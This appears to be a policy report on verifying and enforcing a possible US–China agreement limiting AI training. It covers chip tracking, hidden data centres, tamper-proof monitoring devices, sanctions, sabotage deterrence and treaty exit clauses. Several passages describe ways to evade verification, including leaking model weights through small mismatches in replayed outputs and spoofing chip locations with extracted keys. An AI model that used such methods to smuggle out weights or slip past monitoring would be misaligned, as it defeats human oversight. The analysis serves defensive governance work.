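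A gateway is meant to stop the results of secret computing from leaving the building, but even a perfect one would not stop the computing itself. Cankaya and colleagues found that the biggest leak would be through a model's ordinary answers. The same calculation can come out slightly differently from one run to the next, so whoever replays it has to tolerate small mismatches. An operator could hide about 0.1 bits of information per token (a word or part of a word) in those mismatches. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the leak would be 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

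This is a worst case in which the site runs at full capacity and the operator controls every answer. Some recent software, including an open release from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, makes calculations exactly repeatable. If operators had to use such software and log all their settings, they would have far fewer mismatches to hide information in.

Other leaks through the gateway would be much smaller. An operator could send about a thousand bits a day by faking hardware failures, which is too little to move a model but could carry the answer to a short question. A hidden cable or radio signal would bypass the gateway, so inspectors would still have to watch the building.

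### Following chips from the factory

A gateway helps only at sites the inspectors know about. Scher and Thiergart would look for secret data centres mainly by tracking chips, rather than by searching for the sites directly. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new AI chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, because the industry is concentrated in a few companies. For example, TSMC dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that frontier chips use. A registry would record each chip's location until the chip was destroyed.

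Once a chip is in use, inspectors could check its location remotely. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow down the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and cost less than $1 million over several years. The H100 already has security features that could support these checks. The main weakness, according to Scher and Thiergart, is the secret key that proves a chip's identity. Anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

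The United States could try some of these methods without a treaty, while enforcing its export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video tours of data centres, with an auditor directing the camera, and audits of how much computing a cloud provider allots to each customer. It describes the tours as fairly established and the audits as new.

Chips already sold are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers using public sources have linked 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them, but this doesn't show which building the chips are in. A separate search, limited to large facilities, located 15 percent of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of the other owners, but that about a million chips might remain unaccounted for.

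If inspectors could follow all new chips into monitored sites, they would need to search for hidden stock only once, at the start of an agreement. Tracking every new chip would require inspectors in Chinese chip factories as well as Taiwanese ones. Koopmanschap and Barten don't discuss how either the United States or China would confirm that the other was policing its own companies. According to Harack and colleagues, the most powerful gaming graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so an agreement might also have to track those or restrict what they can do.

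### Hidden sites

Whether outsiders can find an undeclared data centre depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100s use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling equipment. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Few American commercial buildings that small have a cooling tower, so one with a tower would stand out in a satellite image. Software that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in one test, but missed all four smaller ones.

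The table gives their description of each size and the time a site of that size would need to exceed two possible limits. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban it only above 10^27 FLOP.

| H100 chips | What an outsider might notice | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A huge power supply and cooling system | 7 hours | 10 months |
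| 10,000 | Cooling towers on a small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 29 days | 79 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | About 800 years |

A limit of 10^27 would therefore be much easier to verify. A site too small for satellites to detect would take years or decades to exceed it, while 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI limit in a month. But a limit of 10^27 might allow models that governments consider dangerous. If governments later lowered the limit to keep up with better algorithms, they would have to look for smaller sites.

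These estimates assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is hiding one, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think inspectors could rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they consider 100,000 hard to conceal. Some people have suggested that governments could evade a treaty by putting data centres on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect them. However, the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study using public data, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

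### Training across many sites

A cheat might avoid large sites by training one model across many small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents at ordinary internet speeds. Frontier models are far larger, but the startups' work shows that training across distant sites is possible even over slow connections.

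Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how fast data can move in and out of each group of chips. The chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but would have only a slow link to the outside. The link would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow to share the much larger updates that chips normally exchange during training. Inspectors could check the link without seeing any code, and Scher and Thiergart think engineers could build it with minor changes to existing technology. The limit would become less useful if researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication.

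As a precaution, Harack and colleagues assume that distributed training will soon work almost as well as training in one place. They conclude that governments could still verify rules for data centres, but only if small ones were covered too. Covering them would take much more work. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100 H100s. Most of the smaller ones probably have nothing to do with AI, but inspectors would need a way to confirm that.

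### Confidential computing and FlexHEGs

Confidential computing might be the quickest way to check large training runs, because companies already sell chips that support it. Reviews published in 2026 disagree about how much it can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that the versions on AI chips can't yet protect work spread over several chips, which would rule out using them for frontier training. But this comes from a 2025 paper, and Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would remove the restriction, so the claim may not apply to newer chips.

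Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough to start checking commercial models. He would not rely on it to protect state secrets, because companies designed it for business customers and not to withstand an attack by the United States or China. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break SGX, Intel's earlier version for ordinary processors, which supports his caution.

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed second processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a tamper-proof case and monitor everything the chip sends and receives. It could count the chip's operations, compare the contents of its memory with the declared work, or restrict which other chips it can communicate with. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. Governments could also use it to switch chips off as a penalty.

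A rival government would need a reason to trust the device. In *Part III* of a series of reports on FlexHEGs, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each side, and locking it if they disagree. In their example, this raises the extra cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent. Both sides would still need to trust the case, or put one case inside another. Existing commercial designs might not satisfy them, even if public. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards, and a weakness in a physical lock could be even harder to spot.

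Factories would need oversight too. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished devices in great detail. If a manufacturer had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. That may deter a government from secretly training a large model, which takes many chips. But a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model, and inspectors would have only a 0.1 percent chance of picking it.

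### What could start now and what would take years

Published estimates of how soon these methods could be ready range from immediately to about eight years, partly because they describe different things.

| Method | Time needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | None, once inspectors have access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
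| New devices outside the chip, such as taps | Perhaps several months to design, build and deploy | Harack and colleagues |
| One kind of FlexHEG that fits existing chips | Less than two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Counting operations inside new chips | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 more to spread | Aarne and others, cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
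| Checking rules on computing in data centres | Not possible today, but possible after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

The estimate of several months covers only the devices. A working system would also need a neutral data centre, a way to replay calculations, and enough testing to satisfy two hostile governments. This may be why Harack and colleagues give five years for the whole task, although elsewhere they say a few years might be enough. Similarly, Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic version of FlexHEG fairly quickly, but that a very high level of assurance would take longer. In an earlier paper, Petrie and others said strong physical security could take several years.

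None of these timetables has really begun, because all of them assume money and staff that the field doesn't have. In August 2026, Tom Milton estimated in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that about 15 engineers worldwide worked full-time on the technology and that total spending so far was under £15 million. Milton runs Amodo, a British engineering company that builds such devices, and was arguing for government funding. Even if the true figures were five times higher, they would fall short of the serious effort that Harack and colleagues had in mind. If that effort started in 2027, their five years would end in 2032.

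New chips that count their own operations would not become common until between mid-2032 and 2035 if work on them began at the same time. By then, governments might find it harder to make chipmakers include them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that a few companies may not keep making nearly all advanced chips for much longer than the development work takes. Governments that want this option later would have to start funding it before they have an agreement.

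Some pilots began in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a system of network taps and repeated calculations that the company is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded red team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the system, and publishes both failures and successes. Amodo gives no results from either project, so neither project yet shows that the devices can withstand an attack.

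The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic ran a demonstration that, according to Harack, showed organisations could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on each other's private data without revealing the data. He thinks AI companies and safety institutes could use this approach widely today. But the three organisations were cooperating, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how well the method would work with a government that wanted to cheat.

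Rules about how people use a finished model are harder to check than rules about training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use. Companies already sell technology that could support 15 of them, but Ansari judged none adequate when a technically capable state runs the model itself.

The commitments that Washington and Beijing have discussed so far are among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues think governments can't yet verify a joint system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, which the incident channel might one day become. They answer only "maybe" to whether governments could do so in five years. For rules on AI weapons, they expect verification to go from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period. Military devices move around, and armed forces would not want a rival to examine them. An agreement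 on large civilian training runs would place much heavier demands on American and Chinese developers than the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions does, but inspectors would be better able to tell whether anyone had broken it.

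## Enforcing, revising and leaving an agreement

The first sign that a country is breaking an AI agreement will probably be ambiguous. A data centre's power use might not match its declared work, or one employee might describe a project that nobody else admits to. The other side then has to decide how hard to press for answers, and perhaps when to retaliate, while the suspected training may still be going on.

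### From suspicion to finding

Baker and colleagues suggest a series of steps, starting with a simple request for clarification. In past arms control, permanent commissions of experts from both sides have helped settle such questions. The incident channel that the United States and China are planning could also carry these requests, though neither government has proposed this.

If the answer doesn't satisfy the inspectors, they could concentrate on the suspect site, checking more of its records and interviewing more of its staff. They could then ask for more intrusive checks. To protect the developer's secrets, an automated test might normally show inspectors only whether a piece of work complies. During an investigation, the host could let the test show more, and eventually let inspectors read the code. In an emergency, inspectors could demand that the host switch off some or all of its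 AI data centres until they finish. That would stop a violation at a declared site but not at a hidden one, and it would be very expensive if the suspicion was wrong.

A country might also commit many small breaches, each too doubtful to punish. Suppose inspectors find five unrelated incidents and think each has a 30 percent chance of being a real violation. There is an 83 percent chance that at least one is real, yet no single incident would convince a sceptical court. Baker and colleagues propose partial penalties for such cases, or full penalties applied with some probability. Innocent countries would sometimes be penalised too, so before signing, governments may want a good way to contest penalties.

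The MIRI draft treaty sets deadlines for these steps. A member accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can take the matter to the Executive Council that runs the agreement and ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site. The host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

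Scher and colleagues' draft agreement requires the Council to approve each challenge inspection by consensus. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote against it within 12 hours. The draft lets both powers keep gathering intelligence independently and gives them everything the technical body learns, but if an American agency suspected a Chinese site, China could still block the inspection.

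If the Council finds a violation, it can demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. The Council has only two members, so it seems very unlikely to find against either of them.

### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran faced a similar problem. The deal suspended or ended most international sanctions in return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran cheated, the Security Council would normally have had to vote to restore UN sanctions, and Russia or China could have vetoed that.

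The negotiators got round the veto by changing what the Council would vote on. Under Resolution 2231, any country still in the deal could notify the Council that another was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief. If it did not, the old UN sanctions came back automatically, a process known as snapback. A Russian veto of that resolution would therefore help to restore the sanctions.

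The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The United States tried to trigger the snapback in 2020, but most of the Council refused to recognise the attempt because it had left the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. A resolution to keep the sanctions relief got only four of the Council's 15 votes on 19 September. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also got four votes a week later, and the sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

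The clause worked as intended, but the results were poor. Russia and China called the move legally void and refused to recognise the restored sanctions. A snapback can stop a veto from blocking sanctions, but it can't make other countries apply them. Iran said that a recent arrangement with nuclear inspectors no longer applied. Military force had also come before the snapback. Scher and colleagues recount that Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities in June and that the United States joined in nine days later.

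An AI agreement could use the same idea without the Security Council. For example, American chip licences for China could lapse after a complaint unless both governments agreed to continue them. But either government could then end the benefits by itself, on weak evidence or for unrelated reasons. The 2020 attempt shows that this is a realistic worry.

### Withdrawal, sanctions and chip supply

Sanctions are only one possible response to a breach, and a fairly slow one.

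| Response | Who can start it | When it takes effect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching withdrawal | The injured country alone | At once, if its chips have no built-in limits | Restarts the race |
| Sanctions | One country or a group | Months to years | Other countries may keep trading |
| Loss of chip supply | Countries that make chips or chipmaking machines | Gradually, as existing chips age | Existing chips keep running |
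| Withholding a shared key | Any holder of a key | When the current permission expires | The technology isn't ready, and key holders can abuse it |
| Sabotage or force | One country alone | Perhaps hours or days, if it has prepared | Could start a war |

Withdrawing from an agreement in response to a breach is the form of enforcement that needs the least institutional support. Under the law of treaties, a serious breach by one side of a two-party treaty entitles the other to suspend or end it. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaking the INF missile treaty, and left in 2019. Its withdrawal gave up the treaty's whole benefit, because both countries were then free to build the banned missiles again.

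Aarne and Petrie modelled when the threat of a renewed race would deter cheating between two equal powers. If keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each, a power has no reason to cheat as long as

W × (1 − p) × q < 1

Here W is the value of winning the race, p is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and q is the chance that the first to cheat wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe are both worth zero. With W at 1.5 and p at 0.1, the agreement holds if q is below 0.74. With W at 2, q has to be below 0.56, so even a small head start would make cheating worthwhile. Detecting cheating quickly helps the agreement hold because it keeps q near 0.5, the chance of winning an even race.

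By the inequality, the agreement is stable whatever the head start if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − 1/W, or one in three when W is 1.5. (Aarne and Petrie print 1/W, which is right only when W is 2.) In the model, a government is also harder to deter if it thinks losing would be tolerable. If a loser could expect to keep half of what the agreement gave it, the limit on q in the first example would drop from 0.74 to 0.61.

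Finke assumes that the parties can't switch off each other's chips, and concludes that great powers would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth more to a country that expects to keep trading with the others. Sanctions also work through trade, and the MIRI draft lists them among the measures to try before force. But Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

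Losing access to new chips would hurt a country that imports its chips more than it would hurt China, which makes some of its own. The MIRI draft lets members buy AI chips and generally forbids sales to anyone else, so access to chips is also a reward for joining (the ozone treaty used trade rules in a similar way). An embargo would not affect chips already in place. Most of these will be obsolete within a few years, but a member with a large stockpile could leave and do without new supplies for a long time. This is one reason the draft allows the Council to cap chip production.

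### Chips that need several countries' keys

Governments could instead build the penalty into the chips. One of Aarne and Petrie's ideas is an operating licence, a digital permission that each chip needs to keep working. The United States and its allies would hold a key to China's licences, and China a key to theirs. Aarne and Petrie don't expect anyone to use this veto regularly. It would mainly give the trailing country some leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share technology.

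In a second version, the chips would carry rules. A rule might block a chip from training a model above some amount of computing unless the model had passed safety checks. Several major governments would have to sign any change to the rules, so no country could drop them by itself. Each set of rules would expire after perhaps three months, and a chip without current rules would lock, so everyone would have to install the new set.

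When rules expire, a government could demand concessions by refusing to sign the next set while every chip in the system approached its deadline. If it had secretly found a way to unlock its own chips, it could let everyone else's shut down and keep its own running. Aarne and Petrie would let some of the signers, such as a majority, extend the old rules. With three signers, though, two could still combine against the third. If one signature were enough for an extension, a government could publicly accept stricter rules and secretly keep some data centres on the old ones. Alternatively, chips with expired rules could fall back to a short list of safe uses instead of locking, but this would be hard to build into early versions.

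Aarne and Petrie think that an agreement with inspections and no locks would probably be more stable than one with locks built into the chips. If one side cheated, the other could start training at once on its own unrestricted chips. With locks, a country that had broken its own could race ahead while its rival was still looking for a way to remove them. The comparison would change if a very short period of cheating could do catastrophic damage or decide the contest, which they don't find plausible at present.

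The MIRI draft does not include shared keys, but Scher and colleagues mention "mutual killswitches" that would let either power permanently shut off the other's data centres. They also suggest putting important data centres in third countries, whose governments could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement. This would require no new chips, but both Washington and Beijing would have to trust the host country to act against either of them.

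### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could restrain each other even without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. In their view, a country whose rival is close to building superintelligence has a strong reason to sabotage the project first. The rival could lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or keep control of it and might then dominate everyone else.

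"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Sabotage could range from hidden cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Because data centres are fairly easy to attack, the paper argues, MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, and no state could expect to get away with an open bid for dominance. To keep this stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some transparency about what happens inside them.

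One weakness of the nuclear analogy is that nuclear deterrence is meant to prevent an attack, which is usually obvious when it comes, while MAIM has to prevent a development project. A rival would have to decide which training run was the dangerous one before seeing the result. Hendrycks and colleagues list setting thresholds for escalation and watching rival projects among the "wicked" problems that have no clean technical solution. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

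*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because it would make both sides slow down. But it doubts that threats could stop AI progress permanently, and it warns of military escalation. It adds that deterrence could become more dangerous over time, because if developers protected their projects well against sabotage, including cyberattacks, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten with. Hendrycks and colleagues separately urge governments to protect model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors. Some of the same security would also keep out a rival's saboteurs, so following this advice could weaken the milder forms of deterrence and leave the threat of missile strikes.

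MAIM also affects negotiations by changing what happens without a deal. If the leading country expects sabotage, it will expect to gain less from racing, so it should accept terms it would otherwise refuse. The threat won't have this effect if the country doubts its rival would dare to attack.

### Force under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty includes a similar threat. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes. It should try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council first, unless there is no time. It must state publicly what it is attacking and the conditions under which it would stop, and it may not use the danger as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can penalise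 a member that acted without good reason.

Scher and colleagues chose to state this explicitly because they think the threat is central to making the agreement work, and because written conditions may limit its abuse. The draft justifies using force before any attack has occurred as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many governments and lawyers would reject that reading, since the article refers to self-defence "if an armed attack occurs".

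A bigger difficulty is the promise that members will not retaliate against a justified strike or treat it as a provocation. The promise might hold if the target were a small country outside the agreement, but it is hard to believe that an American president would keep it after Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas. For the United States and China, whose cheating matters most, the article probably adds little to the deterrence that their armed forces already provide.

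### How fast a country could break out

Each of these responses has to come before the violator has benefited from cheating. Suppose a country with one million frontier AI chips, about a twentieth of the world's total on the count cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, stops complying with a compute cap. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, the chips together perform 4 × 10^20 operations a second. They would pass 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft, in about 42 minutes, and 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

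The calculation assumes that all the chips work on one model with no loss of efficiency, which nobody could achieve in practice. At a tenth of that performance, the country would need seven hours and 29 days. The table assumes perfect efficiency and shows how much computing the country could do while others went through their procedures.

| Delay | Example | FLOP performed | Multiple of the MIRI limit |
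|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Opening a site after the MIRI Council approves an inspection | 3.5 × 10^25 | 35 |
| 6 days | The accused uses its five days to explain, then opens the site | 2.1 × 10^26 | 210 |
| 30 days | The Iran snapback, from complaint to sanctions | 1.0 × 10^27 | 1,000 |
| 3 months | A chip's rules expire because others won't sign new ones | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3,100 |

A penalty that takes months to impose can't prevent a banned training run, and nobody can be sure of destroying every copy of the finished model. The penalty can deter a government only if its later harm outweighs the gain from the model. Such a penalty may be enough when the gain is commercial. But if the model would help the country withstand sanctions or defeat its rivals, the penalty could come too late to matter.

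Breakout time is how long a country needs, after it stops complying, to gain what the agreement was supposed to prevent. It is probably much longer than the 42 minutes needed to pass the cap, because companies have already trained models above 10^24 FLOP and none has gained a decisive advantage. How much longer is unknown. The negotiators of the Iran deal could estimate breakout time better. They set the limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, which left time for sanctions or force.

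Governments that want to rely on slow penalties therefore have to slow down cheating. Scher and colleagues say that if the world gave up its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it needed to cheat. They rejected this option because people would lose the AI services they use now.

A less drastic option would be to keep the chips in separate groups, with links between groups too slow for training. A group of fewer than about 960 chips could not pass 10^24 FLOP within 30 days. A group of 128, the size Scher and Thiergart suggest, would take seven and a half months to reach that limit. Inspectors would have to make sure that nobody could quickly install faster cables. Otherwise the country could train across groups as soon as it had rewired its data centres.

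### When to loosen the limits

Even if everyone complies, the parties still have to decide when the limits should end. In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke looked at how nine existing treaties handle this. None includes a definition of success that would end the treaty. Their clauses mostly deal with a member that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | Planned duration | Notice before leaving | What happened |
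|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least 14 years | 2 years | Japan's notice ended it in 1936 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later extended indefinitely | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003, but many members dispute this |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
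| Vienna Convention (1985) and Montreal Protocol (1987) on ozone | No end date | 1 year, after the first 4 years | Nobody has left |
| START (1991) | 15 years | 6 months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023; expired in 2026 |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | No end date | 1 year, after the first 3 years | The United States left twice |
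| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its text says three.)

For an AI agreement, Finke imagines a compute cap that the parties raise in steps. He calls the test for each increase a relaxation condition and judges possible conditions by four criteria. In his order of importance, they are:

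- accuracy: whether the condition is met only when the danger has really fallen
- sovereignty: whether governments keep enough freedom to change their minds
- verifiability: whether everyone can agree that the condition has been met
- precedent: whether similar conditions have worked before

A fixed end date for the cap is easy to verify and has good precedents, but reaching it isn't evidence that the danger has fallen. Developers who expected the cap to end on that date could also spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be slightly better evidence. But someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose, and a lack of accidents under the cap doesn't prove that lifting it would be safe.

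Finke gives progress in safety research the highest mark for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. One developer had people spend about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have loosened the cap too early. A council of experts could weigh such evidence, but governments might not accept its judgement about how much risk to take.

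Finke therefore recommends that the parties start with a five-year agreement and set up a new organisation to propose the conditions during that time. The conditions would have to deal with catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes control. If the parties couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He took the idea from the ozone treaties. In 1985 governments agreed in Vienna to do research, and in Montreal two years later they agreed on binding limits. For AI, he would put the limits in place first and work out later how to relax them, because the technology moves much faster than ozone loss.

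The plan favors whichever country wants the limits to end, since that country can refuse every proposed condition and wait. The MIRI draft favors a country that wants to keep the limits, because the agreement has no end date and both the United States and China must agree to any amendment. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but the conference couldn't change the text.

Five years is also a long time for a fixed cap, since better algorithms would keep making it less effective. The parties might have to lower it several times before they discussed raising it.

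### Leaving early

A government may be more willing to join an agreement if it can leave later. Finke cites *Exit, No Exit* (2010), by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, for a full discussion of exit clauses as a reason to participate. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 from an AI agreement over the next year, but to lose 30 if circumstances change and it stays in for the whole year. It thinks the chance of a change is 0.3. If it can't leave, its expected result is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2, so it won't sign. If it can leave with four months' notice, it loses only 10 in the bad case, and its expected result is 4. It would sign with any notice period up to about nine months.

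The same clause makes that government a less reliable partner. The other side has to plan for a 30 percent chance that the government will withdraw with four months' warning. If that happens after the other side has closed a research programme that would take a year to restart, it will be eight months behind. It may respond by keeping the programme open, which makes the agreement less useful to both sides.

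Finke recommends a four-month notice period for withdrawal so that members can leave in time to stay ahead of a country that never signed. He imagines such a country, previously far behind, getting enough chips for a training run at the limit and starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. That notice period is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. If every country able to build frontier AI had signed, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

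Omitting a withdrawal clause would not entirely prevent members from leaving. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally denies a right to withdraw when a treaty doesn't mention one, but it makes an exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks that an outsider about to overtake the members in AI could qualify as such a change. The United States has never ratified the convention, although it accepts much of it as customary law.

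A four-month notice period may suit a member that fears an outsider, but it is less useful to members that fear each other. A member that leaves with a million chips already installed could pass the old cap within an hour of its notice running out, without building anything. Its partners would have four months to prepare, and would most likely use them to get ready to race as well.

Scher and colleagues try to close this gap by making exit very hard. A country may leave their agreement only if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking machines, under supervision. After it leaves, it may still be subject to Protective Actions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily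 find.

In effect, a country that left the agreement would still be bound by the limit. That would reassure the other members if they could enforce it, but a country that wanted to leave in order to race would have no reason to give up its chips first. This requirement would also discourage governments from joining. A president who doubted that AI was dangerous might accept a five-year cap with a right to withdraw, but would be unlikely to sign away his successors' right to own advanced chips.

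## When a chance to negotiate opens and closes

Governments that refuse a limit on AI one year might accept it the next, after an accident, an election or a rival's surprising new model. A negotiating window is a period in which the leaders needed for an agreement are willing and able to negotiate one. Political scientists have two well-known theories of when these windows open, and both explain past windows better than they predict new ones.

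### Ready proposals and hurting stalemates

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, interviewed officials and lobbyists in Washington in the late 1970s to find out why the government took up some issues and ignored others. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he argued that the government acts when officials recognise a problem, specialists have a workable proposal and the politics favour action at the same time. These conditions usually develop separately. A crisis or an election can bring them together, but officials soon turn to something else or leave office. Few people can draft a good proposal that fast, so the specialists who succeed tend to have one ready.

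Kingdon studied a single government, but a treaty needs at least two to be willing at the same time. If Washington and Beijing were each willing to negotiate seriously about AI in one year out of five, and those years were unrelated, both would be willing in only one year out of 25. A shock that frightened both governments would make an overlap much more likely.

In *Ripe for Resolution* (1985), the American political scientist William Zartman argued that enemies in a war negotiate when they are stuck in a stalemate that hurts both of them and both can see a way out. He called such a conflict ripe. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the military facts, since a government that is losing but expects new weapons in the spring will keep fighting.

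Critics object that people usually decide whether a conflict was ripe only after seeing whether talks succeeded, so nothing could prove the theory wrong. Zartman replied that ripeness makes negotiation possible without guaranteeing a deal, and that analysts can look for it beforehand in what leaders say about the harm of continuing the conflict. Such statements help, but leaders often hide how much a conflict is hurting them. Zartman also accepted that pain can make people fight harder. Kingdon's theory has a similar weakness, because after any success someone can find a problem, a proposal and some political will.

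Anyone applying these theories to AI should therefore write down the signs in advance. For example, officials in both capitals might say that neither side can win the race safely, or give negotiators authority to discuss limits on training. Neither government had publicly done either by early December 2026. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that "we're leading in AI by a lot" and that "whoever wins SI wins". *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (Head Topics, 2026) quotes Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese scholar who thinks Beijing's goal in this year's summits was to drag things out and keep talking. If he is right, neither side feels stuck. A race also differs from a stalemated war, in which soldiers die every week, because most of the harm people fear from AI is still in the future.

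### How long past agreements took

Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss could lead even rivals to cooperate fairly quickly. They cite the responses to the 11 September 2001 attacks and the Cuban missile crisis. Both are successes, and looking only at successes would lead us to overestimate how often a shock produces an agreement, so the table adds some slower cases and two failures.

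| Shock | What governments had ready | What they agreed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombings of Japan, August 1945 | A detailed American plan by March 1946 | Nothing: the Baruch Plan failed | – |
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | A draft partial test ban | Washington–Moscow hotline; partial test ban | 8 months; 9 months |
| Three Mile Island reactor accident, March 1979 | Little | Voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents | Nearly 6 years |
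| Discovery of the ozone hole, May 1985 | A framework treaty and a timetable | Montreal Protocol | 28 months |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | The voluntary guidelines | Convention on notifying other countries of accidents | 5 months |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | A 1999 convention on terrorist financing | Binding Security Council resolution | 17 days |
| Anthrax letters, autumn 2001 | A draft inspection protocol for biological weapons | Nothing: the United States still rejected it | – |
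| Covid-19, January 2020 | International health rules from 2005 | Pandemic Agreement, with a key annex left for later | Over 5 years |

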